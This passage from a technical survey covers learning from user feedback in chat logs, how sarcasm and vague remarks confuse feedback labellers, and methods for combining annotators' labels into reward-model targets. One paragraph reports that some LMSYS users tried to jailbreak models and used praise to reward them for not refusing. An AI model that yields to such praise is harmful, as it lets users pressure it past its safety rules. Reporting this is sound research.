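The researchers gave the messages to several models and tested how often each model's inferred preferences picked the best flight from new sets of three. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. A model that used only which flight a message referred to scored 52.8%, one that used only what the wording revealed about preferences scored 57.8%, and a combination scored 59.1%. Two variants that inferred preferences from the wording without modelling how speakers choose among possible messages scored 53.6% and 52.7%, so modelling that choice added about 4 to 5 points. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, so the speakers were unusually clear.

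### Being wrong about the speaker

A pragmatic listener relies on a theory of the speaker, which can be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analyse this risk for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their "literal" human pursues a goal, while their "pedagogic" human acts to teach the robot. Suppose a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take an equally short route on the pavement. A literal person who is happy with walking on grass would take either route half the time, so a robot that starts from even odds should put the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. A pedagogic person who is happy with it would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person wasn't teaching.

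They prove that this mistake is never the better one to make. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the literal and pedagogic human, $R_0$ and $R_1$ the robots that assume each of them, and $U$ the payoff that human and robot share. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\ \le\ U(H_0,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it assumes. The middle step holds because teaching, by definition, makes the literal robot do at least as well as it would without teaching. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with somebody who isn't teaching.

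In data from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who had been asked to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that 30% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the literal model. But simulating that mixture only cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, so people must also have differed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

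A more accurate model of people's behaviour isn't necessarily better for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan construct a dataset of nine observations and two models of how people produce them. One model gives the observations four times the probability that the other does, but it is worse for inferring people's goals from them. It gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other.

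This theorem supports caution about elaborate theories of the speaker, but it doesn't show that labelling ironic text by its literal meaning is safe. Its middle step assumes that people's efforts to communicate help a literal robot, and sarcasm does the opposite. A disappointed user who writes "Brilliant" leaves a literal listener worse off than one who writes "No".

Sumers and colleagues also built a listener that treated the guide's focus as uncertain and used the remark to infer whether the guide was thinking only of the current mushroom patch or also of later ones. It averaged a reward of 0.94, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for versions that each assumed one answer and 0.79 for one that read remarks literally. A similar labeller for chat logs would assign some probability to the user being sincere and some to the user being sarcastic.

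### Five categories of feedback

Chat logs contain millions of remarks, so modeling each speaker in detail is impractical. Researchers usually sort the remarks into categories instead. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* uses four negative categories and one positive. For the counts below, one of the paper's researchers annotated 300 conversations by hand from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log.

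| Category | What the user does | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Only points out an error | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | 24 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the answer was good, or thanks the model | 9 |

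The researchers wanted categories that follow directly from the text "without requiring complex subjective interpretation". This is close to a literal rule, and they chose it for its simplicity. A second annotator relabelled some of the conversations and agreed with the first on what counted as feedback with a kappa of 0.65.

They then gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its category, or to answer "No Feedback" if it found none. The prompt doesn't mention sarcasm. It defines positive feedback as the user saying that the assistant did a good job or thanking it, so taken literally, it counts a sarcastic "Thanks a lot" as praise. The human annotator's guidelines don't mention sarcasm either, and give "Great!" as an example of praise. But they include an instruction to look at the whole conversation after finding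 a candidate, which gives a human reader some chance of noticing sarcasm.

Neither the prompt nor the guidelines mentions vague remarks. "Hm, okay" doesn't clearly belong to any of the five categories, so it probably ends up under "No Feedback", along with messages that only ask the next question.

Mixtral labeled 134 pieces of text in the annotated conversations as feedback, and 58 of them matched the human annotation, a precision of 43%. The human annotation contained 101 cases, so recall was 57%. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, after the model explained how it worked, a user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral called this a request for clarification, but the annotator considered it a new question.

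Vaguer instructions worked far worse. When the researchers asked Mixtral to find any text that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate it from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human annotation. It often picked out the user's original request, which can't be feedback on the answer. Asking for a confidence score didn't help either, because Mixtral gave the highest score over 96% of the time.

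Running the original prompt on the full log produced about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative for each positive. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that received positive feedback. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 77% of the time.

Most of that improvement probably came from training on chats of any kind. When the model was trained on the same number of random chats instead, three automatic judges preferred it to the original model in 64%, 68% and 75% of comparisons. They preferred the model trained on praised answers in 70%, 72% and 78%. Selecting praised answers therefore added 3 to 6 percentage points, despite the noisy labels.

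### Denser labels and mixed results

The example of the user who praised an answer and asked the model to continue from step 17 comes from a study by Liu and colleagues, who used the same five categories. They labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, a log of people using ChatGPT models for everyday tasks. On a shared sample, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact category.

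In the randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards counted as feedback, nearly all of it negative. This is partly because, under the categories used, asking for more detail counts as a complaint. A user who is happy with the assistant can easily generate a dozen negative labels while working through a long task.

The rule for messages that fit several categories also has a gap. Its published order ranks only the negative categories and states that positive and negative labels never overlap. But the message about step 17 fits both a positive and a negative category, and "Great, another answer that ignores my question" does too if an annotator counts "Great" as positive.

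Liu and colleagues also wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini, with examples for each category. On the fully labelled conversations, accuracy rose from 30% with the earlier prompt to 55% with the new one for the three-way choice, and from 22% to 49% for the exact category. Their paper prints only part of the new prompt. That part doesn't mention sarcasm or vague remarks, and it assigns "NEU" to messages without feedback.

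It was particularly poor at detecting praise. The annotators agreed with only 26% of its positive labels, and it found 32% of the messages they considered positive. These percentages are rough because they rest on few messages (8 out of 25 would give the 32%). Still, a developer who used these labels as rewards would reward many answers that nobody had praised.

Even correctly labelled praise can be misleading. In both logs, requests whose answers drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read through them and found users who praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the LMSYS requests came from users who were trying to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and used praise to encourage it. An intended-meaning rule doesn't help here, because these users really were pleased. A pragmatic listener might do better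 by recognising that the praise was meant to influence the next answer.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on feedback in several ways. One method raised the probability of praised answers and lowered that of criticised ones. The others used new answers written by GPT-4o-mini. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data:

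| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

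Using the content of the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but worse scores on WildBench than ignoring the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear, detailed instructions less closely.

The comparison has another weakness. When GPT-4o-mini was shown the complaint, it also saw the older model's unsatisfactory answer, whereas without the complaint it saw only the request. Seeing that answer may have made its new answers worse, whether or not the complaint was useful.

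### When the judge misses the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who developed the five categories, have since challenged the view that user feedback is too noisy to be of much use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they had models revise flawed answers with and without feedback, showing them the flawed answer both times. This removes the problem with the weak first draft.

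The flawed answers were of two kinds. For the first, another model planted a single error in a good answer to a difficult question, for example by swapping cause and effect, and then wrote a complaint about it as a simulated user. The second kind came from real conversations in which users had complained. The two revising models were Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B.

An automatic checker was given the feedback and checked whether each revision fixed the problem. A separate judge then compared the two revisions without the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so the judge should always have preferred the one made with feedback.

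| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback clearly helped with the planted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong. Even just telling a model that its answer was wrong raised the share of fixed answers by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. A vague complaint can therefore be useful, as long as the labeller recognises it as a complaint.

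The results for real complaints are less certain. When people checked 65 of the automatic checker's decisions on them, agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The checker also counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written with access to the feedback. The judge could call a tie, so the 34% doesn't mean that it preferred the unfixed answer in all the other cases.

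The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the error on its own, but in only 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. Models seem to be worst at judging the errors they can't find by themselves, which are the errors for which a user's complaint is most valuable.

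This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. They also used an automatic judge, a reward model, to compare GPT-4o-mini's answers written with and without the complaint. On LMSYS, the answers written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it was not. But nobody has yet repeated the training experiments with a better judge, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them.

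The two studies also selected their feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. They give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is clear, but a model that learned from it would give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them. Liu and colleagues did not filter their feedback in this way.

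The 2026 study also discarded all positive feedback, so a labeller who mistakes sarcastic thanks for praise removes a complaint from its data. In the 2024 study, which fine-tuned a model on praised answers, the same mistake adds a bad answer to the examples the model learns to imitate.

### Language models as labellers of irony

The evaluations of these labellers don't report sarcastic messages separately, so they can't show how often the models recognised irony. In the 2024 study, Mixtral never confused positive with negative feedback, but the annotated conversations contained only 9 positive cases. The human annotator's guidelines didn't mention sarcasm either. If Mixtral and the annotator both read a sarcastic thank-you as sincere, the comparison would count Mixtral's label as correct.

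GPT-3.5 agreed only weakly with human readers about irony, and the shopping-task judge mistook giving up politely for praise. Newer models surely recognise more irony than GPT-3.5 or Mixtral did, but a model that follows its prompt to the letter could recognise sarcastic thanks and still label them positive, because the prompt defines thanks that way.

Small error rates matter because praise is so rare. At the ratio of 15 complaints to each piece of praise, if 2% of complaints are sarcastic thanks (an invented figure), there are 0.3 sarcastic thanks for every sincere one. If the labeller labels all of them positive, 23% of its positive labels are on complaints. If it misses 30% of the sarcasm and mistakes 13% of the sincere praise for sarcasm, as the human readers in *iSarcasm* did, that share falls to 9%.

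Labelling sincere praise as negative does much less harm. With the same error rates, sincere praise would make up less than 1% of the negative labels. A developer who trains only on praised answers can therefore use a labeller that discards doubtful praise, provided this doesn't remove more praise from some kinds of response than from others. The developer can also check positive labels by hand. If the error rate is near 9%, checking 300 labels would usually give an estimate of it within about 3 percentage points.

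Recognising sarcasm more accurately depends on knowing whether the answer was good. Suppose 20% of satisfied users write "Thanks a lot" and 5% of dissatisfied users write it sarcastically. If 90% of users would be satisfied with the answer, the chance that the thanks are sarcastic is about 3%. If only 10% would be satisfied, the chance is about 69%. A labeller that reasons this way uses its own estimate of the answer's quality to decide what the user meant.

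That is a problem if language models are weakest at judging errors they couldn't have found themselves. When an answer contains such an error, the labeller will rate the answer as fine and label the sarcastic thanks as sincere. It would then miss sarcasm in just those cases where the user had information that the model lacked. No experiment has tested this directly, but it follows from the calculation if the finding about judges carries over to labelling. The user's next action could help, because someone who writes "Thanks a lot" and then asks the same question again was probably not satisfied, however the labeller rates the answer.

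## Combining several annotators' answers into one training target

When several people label the same sarcastic remark, one labeller's mistake matters less, but the developer has to combine their answers into one training target. Suppose three of five people label "Great, another answer that ignores my question" as praise and two label it as a complaint. Depending on how the developer combines these labels, the reward model may learn to treat the remark as clear praise, a clear complaint or something in between.

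### Majority votes and agreement thresholds

Most projects take a majority vote. If three of five annotators read a remark as praise, it gets the hard label "praise", and training treats it the same as a remark that all five read as praise.

When annotators disagree at random, majority voting exaggerates the differences between rewards but keeps their order. If each annotator has a 60% chance of recording praise for a certain kind of remark, at least three out of five do so with probability

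$$0.6^5+5(0.6^4)(0.4)+10(0.6^3)(0.4^2)\approx 0.68$$

If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of preferring one response to another, the majority of five annotators will prefer it about 68% of the time. A reward model that reproduces the majority labels learns a reward gap of 0.77 between the two responses, while one trained on the individual labels would learn 0.41. With 51 annotators, the majority would prefer the response about 93% of the time. When the chance is 40%, majority voting lowers it by as much as it raises a 60% chance. The reward gap therefore depends partly on how many annotators the project hired.

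An agreement threshold drops items on which too few annotators agree. The 60% threshold in the SemEval-2016 stance data would barely keep the example remark. An 80% threshold would remove it, with the same risk of selection bias as dropping vague remarks.

Votes can also have different weights. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,516 replies to rumours on X, in nine languages, labelled by stance. Annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and anyone who chose 3 or lower also had to name a second-choice label or choose "highly uncertain". One of the dataset's eight methods for combining answers weights each vote by confidence. If the three people who recorded praise for the example remark rated their confidence 3 and the two who recorded a complaint rated theirs 5, the complaint would win. People use such scales differently, so another method first adjusts each annotator's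 confidence according to how well they agree with the others.

Including confidence and second choices raised average agreement between annotators, measured by cosine similarity, from 0.49 to 0.60. Part of this rise is automatic. Two annotators who choose different labels with certainty score 0, but they score more than 0 once both spread some weight over other labels, even if only because they are unsure.

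### Adjudication by a further annotator

A project can also have an additional person settle disagreements, as the fourth annotator did for *Mawqif-XT*. That person's own convention then determines the label of every disputed item. If they go by intended meaning, the example remark is labeled a complaint, and it would be even if four of the five annotators had recorded praise.

Li and colleagues had two people label each reply, and a third only if the first two disagreed. The total of 18,280 annotations implies that about 40% of replies needed a third label. When all three labels differed, the majority-vote method picked one at random.

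With two classes, asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same hard labels as asking three every time, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. But it distorts the vote shares. If each annotator has a 60% chance of recording praise, the first two agree 52% of the time and the item looks unanimous. Three annotators would all agree only 28% of the time. A project that wants to keep a record of disagreement should therefore collect the same number of votes for every item.

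### The Dawid-Skene model of annotator error

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how often each annotator makes mistakes and weights the votes accordingly. It assumes that each item $i$ has one true label $t_i$. When the true label is $k$, annotator $j$ answers $l$ with a fixed probability $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$, independently of the other annotators. The probability of each possible true label is then

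$$P(t_i=k\mid\text{answers})\ \propto\ \pi_k\prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer and $\pi_k$ is how common class $k$ is. Nobody knows the error rates in advance. The method starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

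If praise and complaints are equally common and all five annotators are right 80% of the time, a 3–2 vote for praise gives an 80% probability that praise is the true label. Two votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining one is four times as likely if the true label is praise. If 50 people split 30 to 20, ten votes remain, and the odds in favour of praise are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, even though the share of votes for praise is still 60%. When people really do read a remark in two ways, more votes should confirm the 60%, but the model turns them into near certainty because it allows only one true label.

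Mixed labelling conventions also violate the model's assumption that annotators err independently. Suppose three of the five annotators follow the literal rule and two follow the intended-meaning rule. On ironic praise, the same three always disagree with the same two. In the earlier example, 2% of the remarks about response X and 20% of those about response Y were ironic praise. Fitted to 100 remarks about each response, the model would estimate that the three literal annotators never err and that the two who follow the intended-meaning rule mislabel 23% of the praise (22 of 97 remarks). It would then treat every ironic remark as praise, with certainty.

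### Soft labels and individual labels

A soft label keeps the vote shares. The example remark becomes 60% praise and 40% complaint, and the training loss is

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\log q_{ik}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the share of item $i$'s annotators who chose class $k$ and $q_{ik}$ is the model's predicted probability. As before, the best prediction is the label frequency, here 60%.

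Soft labels became popular after Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H in 2019, which has labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 small photographs. In 2021 Uma and colleagues surveyed ways of learning from annotators' disagreement, and Fornaciari and colleagues suggested that soft labels help most with ambiguous texts.

Training on soft labels is often the same as leaving the annotators' answers alone. If $n_{ik}$ of the $m_i$ annotators of item $i$ chose class $k$, then $n_{ik}=m_i\,p_{ik}$, and the ordinary loss over every individual label is

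$$-\sum_i\sum_k n_{ik}\log q_{ik}=-\sum_i m_i\sum_k p_{ik}\log q_{ik}$$

When every item has the same number of labels, $m$, this loss equals $m\,L_{\text{soft}}$, which has its minimum in the same place as $L_{\text{soft}}$. A reward model trained on all its annotators' labels therefore already learns vote shares. When the number of labels varies, items with more labels count for more. In the design that adds a third annotator after a disagreement, disputed items would get one and a half times the weight of the others.

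Developers can also draw one annotator's label at random for each item on every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) that this gives the same average loss as training on the annotators' vote shares (soft labels), with added noise that is largest for disputed items. On CIFAR-10H, models trained on drawn labels and on soft labels had almost identical cross-entropy against people's votes (0.505 and 0.510, where lower is better), while majority labels gave 0.728. With only five votes per photograph, drawn labels did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), perhaps because the vote shares were unreliable. With only five runs of each method, however, this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

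The choice between hard and soft labels matters more when annotators disagree more often. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba sarcasm dataset with three votes per text, the annotators were unanimous on 84% of the texts, so the two kinds of label differ on only 16%. In *EPIC*, the English irony corpus, they differ on two thirds.

### Two lookalikes: smoothed labels and softmax scores

Label smoothing also replaces 100% with a lower target, but it ignores how annotators voted. It takes a fixed share of every label, such as 10%, and spreads it evenly over all classes. With two classes, every majority label then becomes 95%, whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the rank correlation between models' uncertainty and people's disagreement. It was 0.39 for soft labels, 0.29 for majority labels and 0.21 for smoothed labels.

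Some researchers produce soft labels with a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides by the total. The result depends heavily on whether the numbers are vote counts or vote shares:

| Votes (praise–complaint) | Vote share | Softmax of counts | Softmax of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| 30–20 | 60% | 99.995% | 55% |

Applying a softmax to vote shares leaves substantial doubt in the target even when the annotators are unanimous. A softmax of vote counts can give near certainty when a large panel is divided, as the Dawid-Skene model does. With two equally common classes, the softmax of counts equals the Dawid-Skene probability for annotators who are each right 73% of the time.

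*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) converts votes into soft labels with a softmax but doesn't specify whether it is applied to vote counts or something else. In one example, annotators disagreed slightly about whether an English text was ironic, and its soft label is 0.9 to 0.1. If those numbers were vote shares, the text would need at least seven votes, but the corpus averages fewer than five per text. A softmax of counts gives 0.88 whenever one side leads by two votes, so the paper probably used counts.

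### What the 60% measures

If all five annotators tried to work out what the author meant and disagreed, the 60% is a rough estimate of how readers interpret the remark, since another five people might split differently. But if three annotators followed the literal rule and two followed the intended-meaning rule, none of them was in doubt about the remark. The 60% is then the share of the project's annotators who follow the literal rule, and it would be the same for every piece of ironic praise, however obvious the irony.

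A milder version of this probably affects most datasets. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic label 6,731 YouTube comments for sexism. The same three people labelled every comment in a given dialect. Of the three Moroccan annotators, the strictest labelled 55% of the comments as sexist and the most lenient 33%, although everyone in the study scored at least 95% on clear test cases. A 2–1 split among them may show only that two people had a lower threshold than the third.

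Methods for combining annotators' answers treat this kind of disagreement very differently. The table applies them to responses X and Y, assuming that every remark has labels from three annotators who judge its literal meaning and two who judge its intended meaning.

| Method | Label for ironic praise | X positive | Y positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 60% threshold or Dawid-Skene | Praise | 47% | 50% |
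| 80% threshold | Dropped | 46% | 38% |
| Adjudicator who follows intended meaning | Complaint | 45% | 30% |
| Soft labels | 60% praise | 46% | 42% |

Given the same answers, majority voting ranks Y first and soft labels rank X first. Soft labels are less sensitive to who was hired. Replacing one literal annotator with one who follows the intended-meaning rule reverses the ranking under majority voting, while under soft labels Y overtakes X only if more than 83% of the annotators follow the literal rule (15 points of sincere praise divided by 18 points of irony). Soft labels still shrink X's true lead from 15 points to 4.

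### Soft labels and the majority's verdict

Much of the enthusiasm for soft labels comes from studies in which they also improved predictions of the majority label. In *Multi-Perspective Stance Detection* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2024), three people judged the stance of news articles on controversial topics. One model trained on majority labels and another on three copies of each article, each with one person's label. Training on the copies is equivalent to training on vote shares, by the derivation above. The best F-score against the majority label was 40 with majority labels and 50 with the copies. However, the copies also tripled the number of training steps over the same four passes. The BERT model trained on majority labels reached only 27, which suggests that it had not finished learning.

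A follow-up, *Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025), used summaries of the articles and true soft labels. With RoBERTa, the better of its two language models, soft labels raised the F-score from 57.2 to 61.9. Accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, which means six more of the 139 test articles were classified correctly. *Perspectives in Play* reported results for the same collection of 897 articles and the same type of model, but its majority-vote version scored 45.6. The 57.2 and 45.6 appear to be for the same baseline, yet they differ by 11.6 points, more than twice the 4.7-point gain from soft labels in *Embracing Diversity*.

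To compare the two methods, both papers also removed every text without a majority label. This excluded the stance articles on which all three annotators disagreed, where soft labels can add the most.

*Perspectives in Play* also tested irony, using *EPIC*. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on three other datasets. They kept a pretrained model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. In the table, "distance" is the gap between a model's predictions and people's votes, and lower is better. The papers use different formulas for it, so distances are comparable only within a row.

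| Task | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Distance, majority labels | Distance, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (Muscato and colleagues) | 79.1% | 74.4% | 0.655 | 0.134 |
| Stance (Muscato and colleagues) | 46.8% | 58.3% | 0.281 | 0.085 |
| Politeness (Singh and colleagues) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (Singh and colleagues) | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
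| Ambiguous photographs (Singh and colleagues) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels bring a model's predictions closer to people's votes in every case, but they sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in distance of 32%, but that figure matches only the photographs. The average across their three datasets is 20%.

The irony row shows results for RoBERTa, where majority labels gave better accuracy but soft labels gave a better F-score (69.4 against 66.8). The F-score is more informative here because it averages over both classes. About three quarters of the texts in *EPIC* have the majority label "not ironic", so a model that always gave that answer would be about as accurate as the soft-label model. With BERT, soft labels beat majority labels on both measures.

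The distance of 0.655 is hard to believe. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a model that agrees with the majority on 79% of texts cannot average more than about 0.46, because its answers on those texts match those of most annotators. The researchers must have calculated the distance differently, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Soft labels seem to help more where texts are ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), they added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on ambiguous images, beyond the gain from correcting the majority label. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave a step unstated. With soft labels, a model found 71% of the implicit ones, up from 61%. Annotators disagree most about these arguments, and majority voting tends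 to label them "none". The paper notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

### Predicting the votes on sarcasm and irony

The third Learning with Disagreements competition asked systems to predict the disagreement itself. Two of its four datasets were the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, with its six-point ratings, and the irony corpus *MultiPICo*. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that 15 teams took part. One task was to predict the distribution of votes for each text, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. Lower scores are better:

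| | Sarcasm, distribution | Irony, distribution | Sarcasm, each annotator | Irony, each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Most common answer every time | 1.17 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Random answers | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

For sarcasm, the first score is the average number of points the predicted votes would have to move on the rating scale to match the real ones. The irony score is twice the error in the predicted share of votes, so the best system missed the share by 21 percentage points and the constant answer by 26.

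Five votes limit how well any system can do, so that improvement is not as small as it looks. If exactly 30% of all possible annotators would call a text ironic, a system that predicted 30% would still miss the share in a random panel of five by 17 percentage points on average.

The winning system, Opt-ICL, filled a language model's prompt with as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit, predicted that person's answer, and combined the predictions for all annotators into a distribution. The second- and third-placed systems also predicted individual annotators' answers first. Past labels helped Opt-ICL a great deal, while annotators' age, gender and other demographics made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that demographic groups explain little of the disagreement about irony. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition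 didn't test how well these systems predict a new annotator's answers.

*SCRum-9* doesn't test this, because Li and colleagues trained no models on their different targets and scored existing models only against majority votes. In one comparison they also accepted the annotators' second choice when a model missed the first. F-scores rose by about 0.1, but accepting a second answer can only raise them.

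### Finding the texts people disagree about

A model's predictions can match the annotators' votes more closely on average without the model learning which texts annotators disagree on. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested for this with the sexism data, where the three annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. They trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator.

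Averaged over the three dialects, all three methods had an F-score of about 0.75 against the majority label. Soft labels reduced the average distance from the votes slightly, from 0.508 to 0.486, and separate outputs reduced it to 0.470. But only 5 of 16 comparisons with majority-label training showed a clear difference in distance, and in one of those majority-label training had the smaller distance.

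The average change is small because it combines two larger, opposite effects. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. A model that made less confident predictions on every comment would produce the same pattern.

The researchers tested whether the models' predictions were less certain for comments that annotators disagreed on. They ranked comments by how close each prediction was to 50%, then scored each model by the chance that a disputed comment ranked above a unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on soft labels scored 0.60 to 0.66, and a simple word-frequency classifier trained only on majority labels scored 0.59 to 0.60. The soft-label models beat this baseline by 0.01 to 0.08. GPT-5.6 Terra, a far more capable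 model, scored 0.54 to 0.62 when prompted to predict the annotators' votes.

Some of this failure is due to the small panels. A comment that 90% of possible annotators would call sexist will still split a panel of three 27% of the time, and no model can predict which panels will split. The scores would probably be higher with 10 or 20 votes per comment. Even so, a developer with three votes per comment shouldn't rely on a soft-label model's uncertainty to find the ironic comments that need a second look.

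### How the metric can decide the winner

If 60% of annotators label the example remark as praise, a model trained on majority labels might give praise a probability of 99%, while one trained on soft labels might give it 60%.

| Measure | Predicts 99% | Predicts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | Correct | Correct |
| Cross-entropy against the votes (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.67 |
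| Distance between predicted and actual vote shares | 0.78 | 0 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy against the majority | 1 point | 40 points |

The models score equally on the first measure, the soft-label model does better on the next two, and the majority-label model does better on the last. This probably explains why soft-label models seemed less well calibrated than the others in *Embracing Diversity*. The researchers compared the models' confidence with majority labels, and by that standard a model that predicts vote shares perfectly is underconfident.

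A reward model's reward is a log-odds, so predictions of 60% and 99% give very different rewards, 0.41 and 4.60. Accuracy against the majority label scores both predictions the same. Yet *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) observed that most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement still evaluated them against hard labels.

Bazaid and Zubiaga note that in EXIST 2023, a contest on detecting sexism in tweets, the team that ranked first against majority labels came between 14th and 16th against the vote distributions. The two rankings were fairly similar in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the previous Learning with Disagreements competition. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), models trained on hard labels had the highest F-score, but models trained on soft labels fitted the votes better. The hard labels in that study included every emotion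 chosen by at least one annotator, not only those chosen by a majority.

Measures of distance have biases of their own. Cross-entropy is 0.67 even for a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split, so datasets with more disagreement get worse scores even when the model is equally good. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with the absolute difference between predicted and actual vote shares for irony. The best prediction under that measure is the median vote share, not the mean. If annotators independently call a certain kind of text ironic 20% of the time, more than half of all panels of three will have no votes for irony, so the best prediction is 0%, whereas under cross-entropy it would be the correct 20%. One team trained directly on the absolute difference and tied for first place on irony, but a reward model trained that way would no longer reproduce the label frequencies.

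Another weakness, according to *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), is that a model can score well on disputed texts by always predicting about 50%, because the vote shares on those texts are all fairly close to 50%. The paper therefore also reports whether the model's uncertainty rises and falls with the annotators' disagreement, which it cannot do if the model always makes the same prediction.

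## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model trained on soft labels can learn that annotators prefer one response to another by 60 votes to 40, but it represents this split as a single gap between two scores, 0.41 on the log-odds scale. The gap would be the same whether every annotator was nearly indifferent and chose the first response 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators loved that response and 40% hated it. An ironic response can easily produce the second pattern, because some readers enjoy the joke and others see only bad advice.

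### How a single score adds up different preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a preference label but is missing from the reward model's input. Annotators' identities are usually hidden context, and so are the labelling rules they followed. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of winning. For response $a$ among $n$ responses it is

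$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

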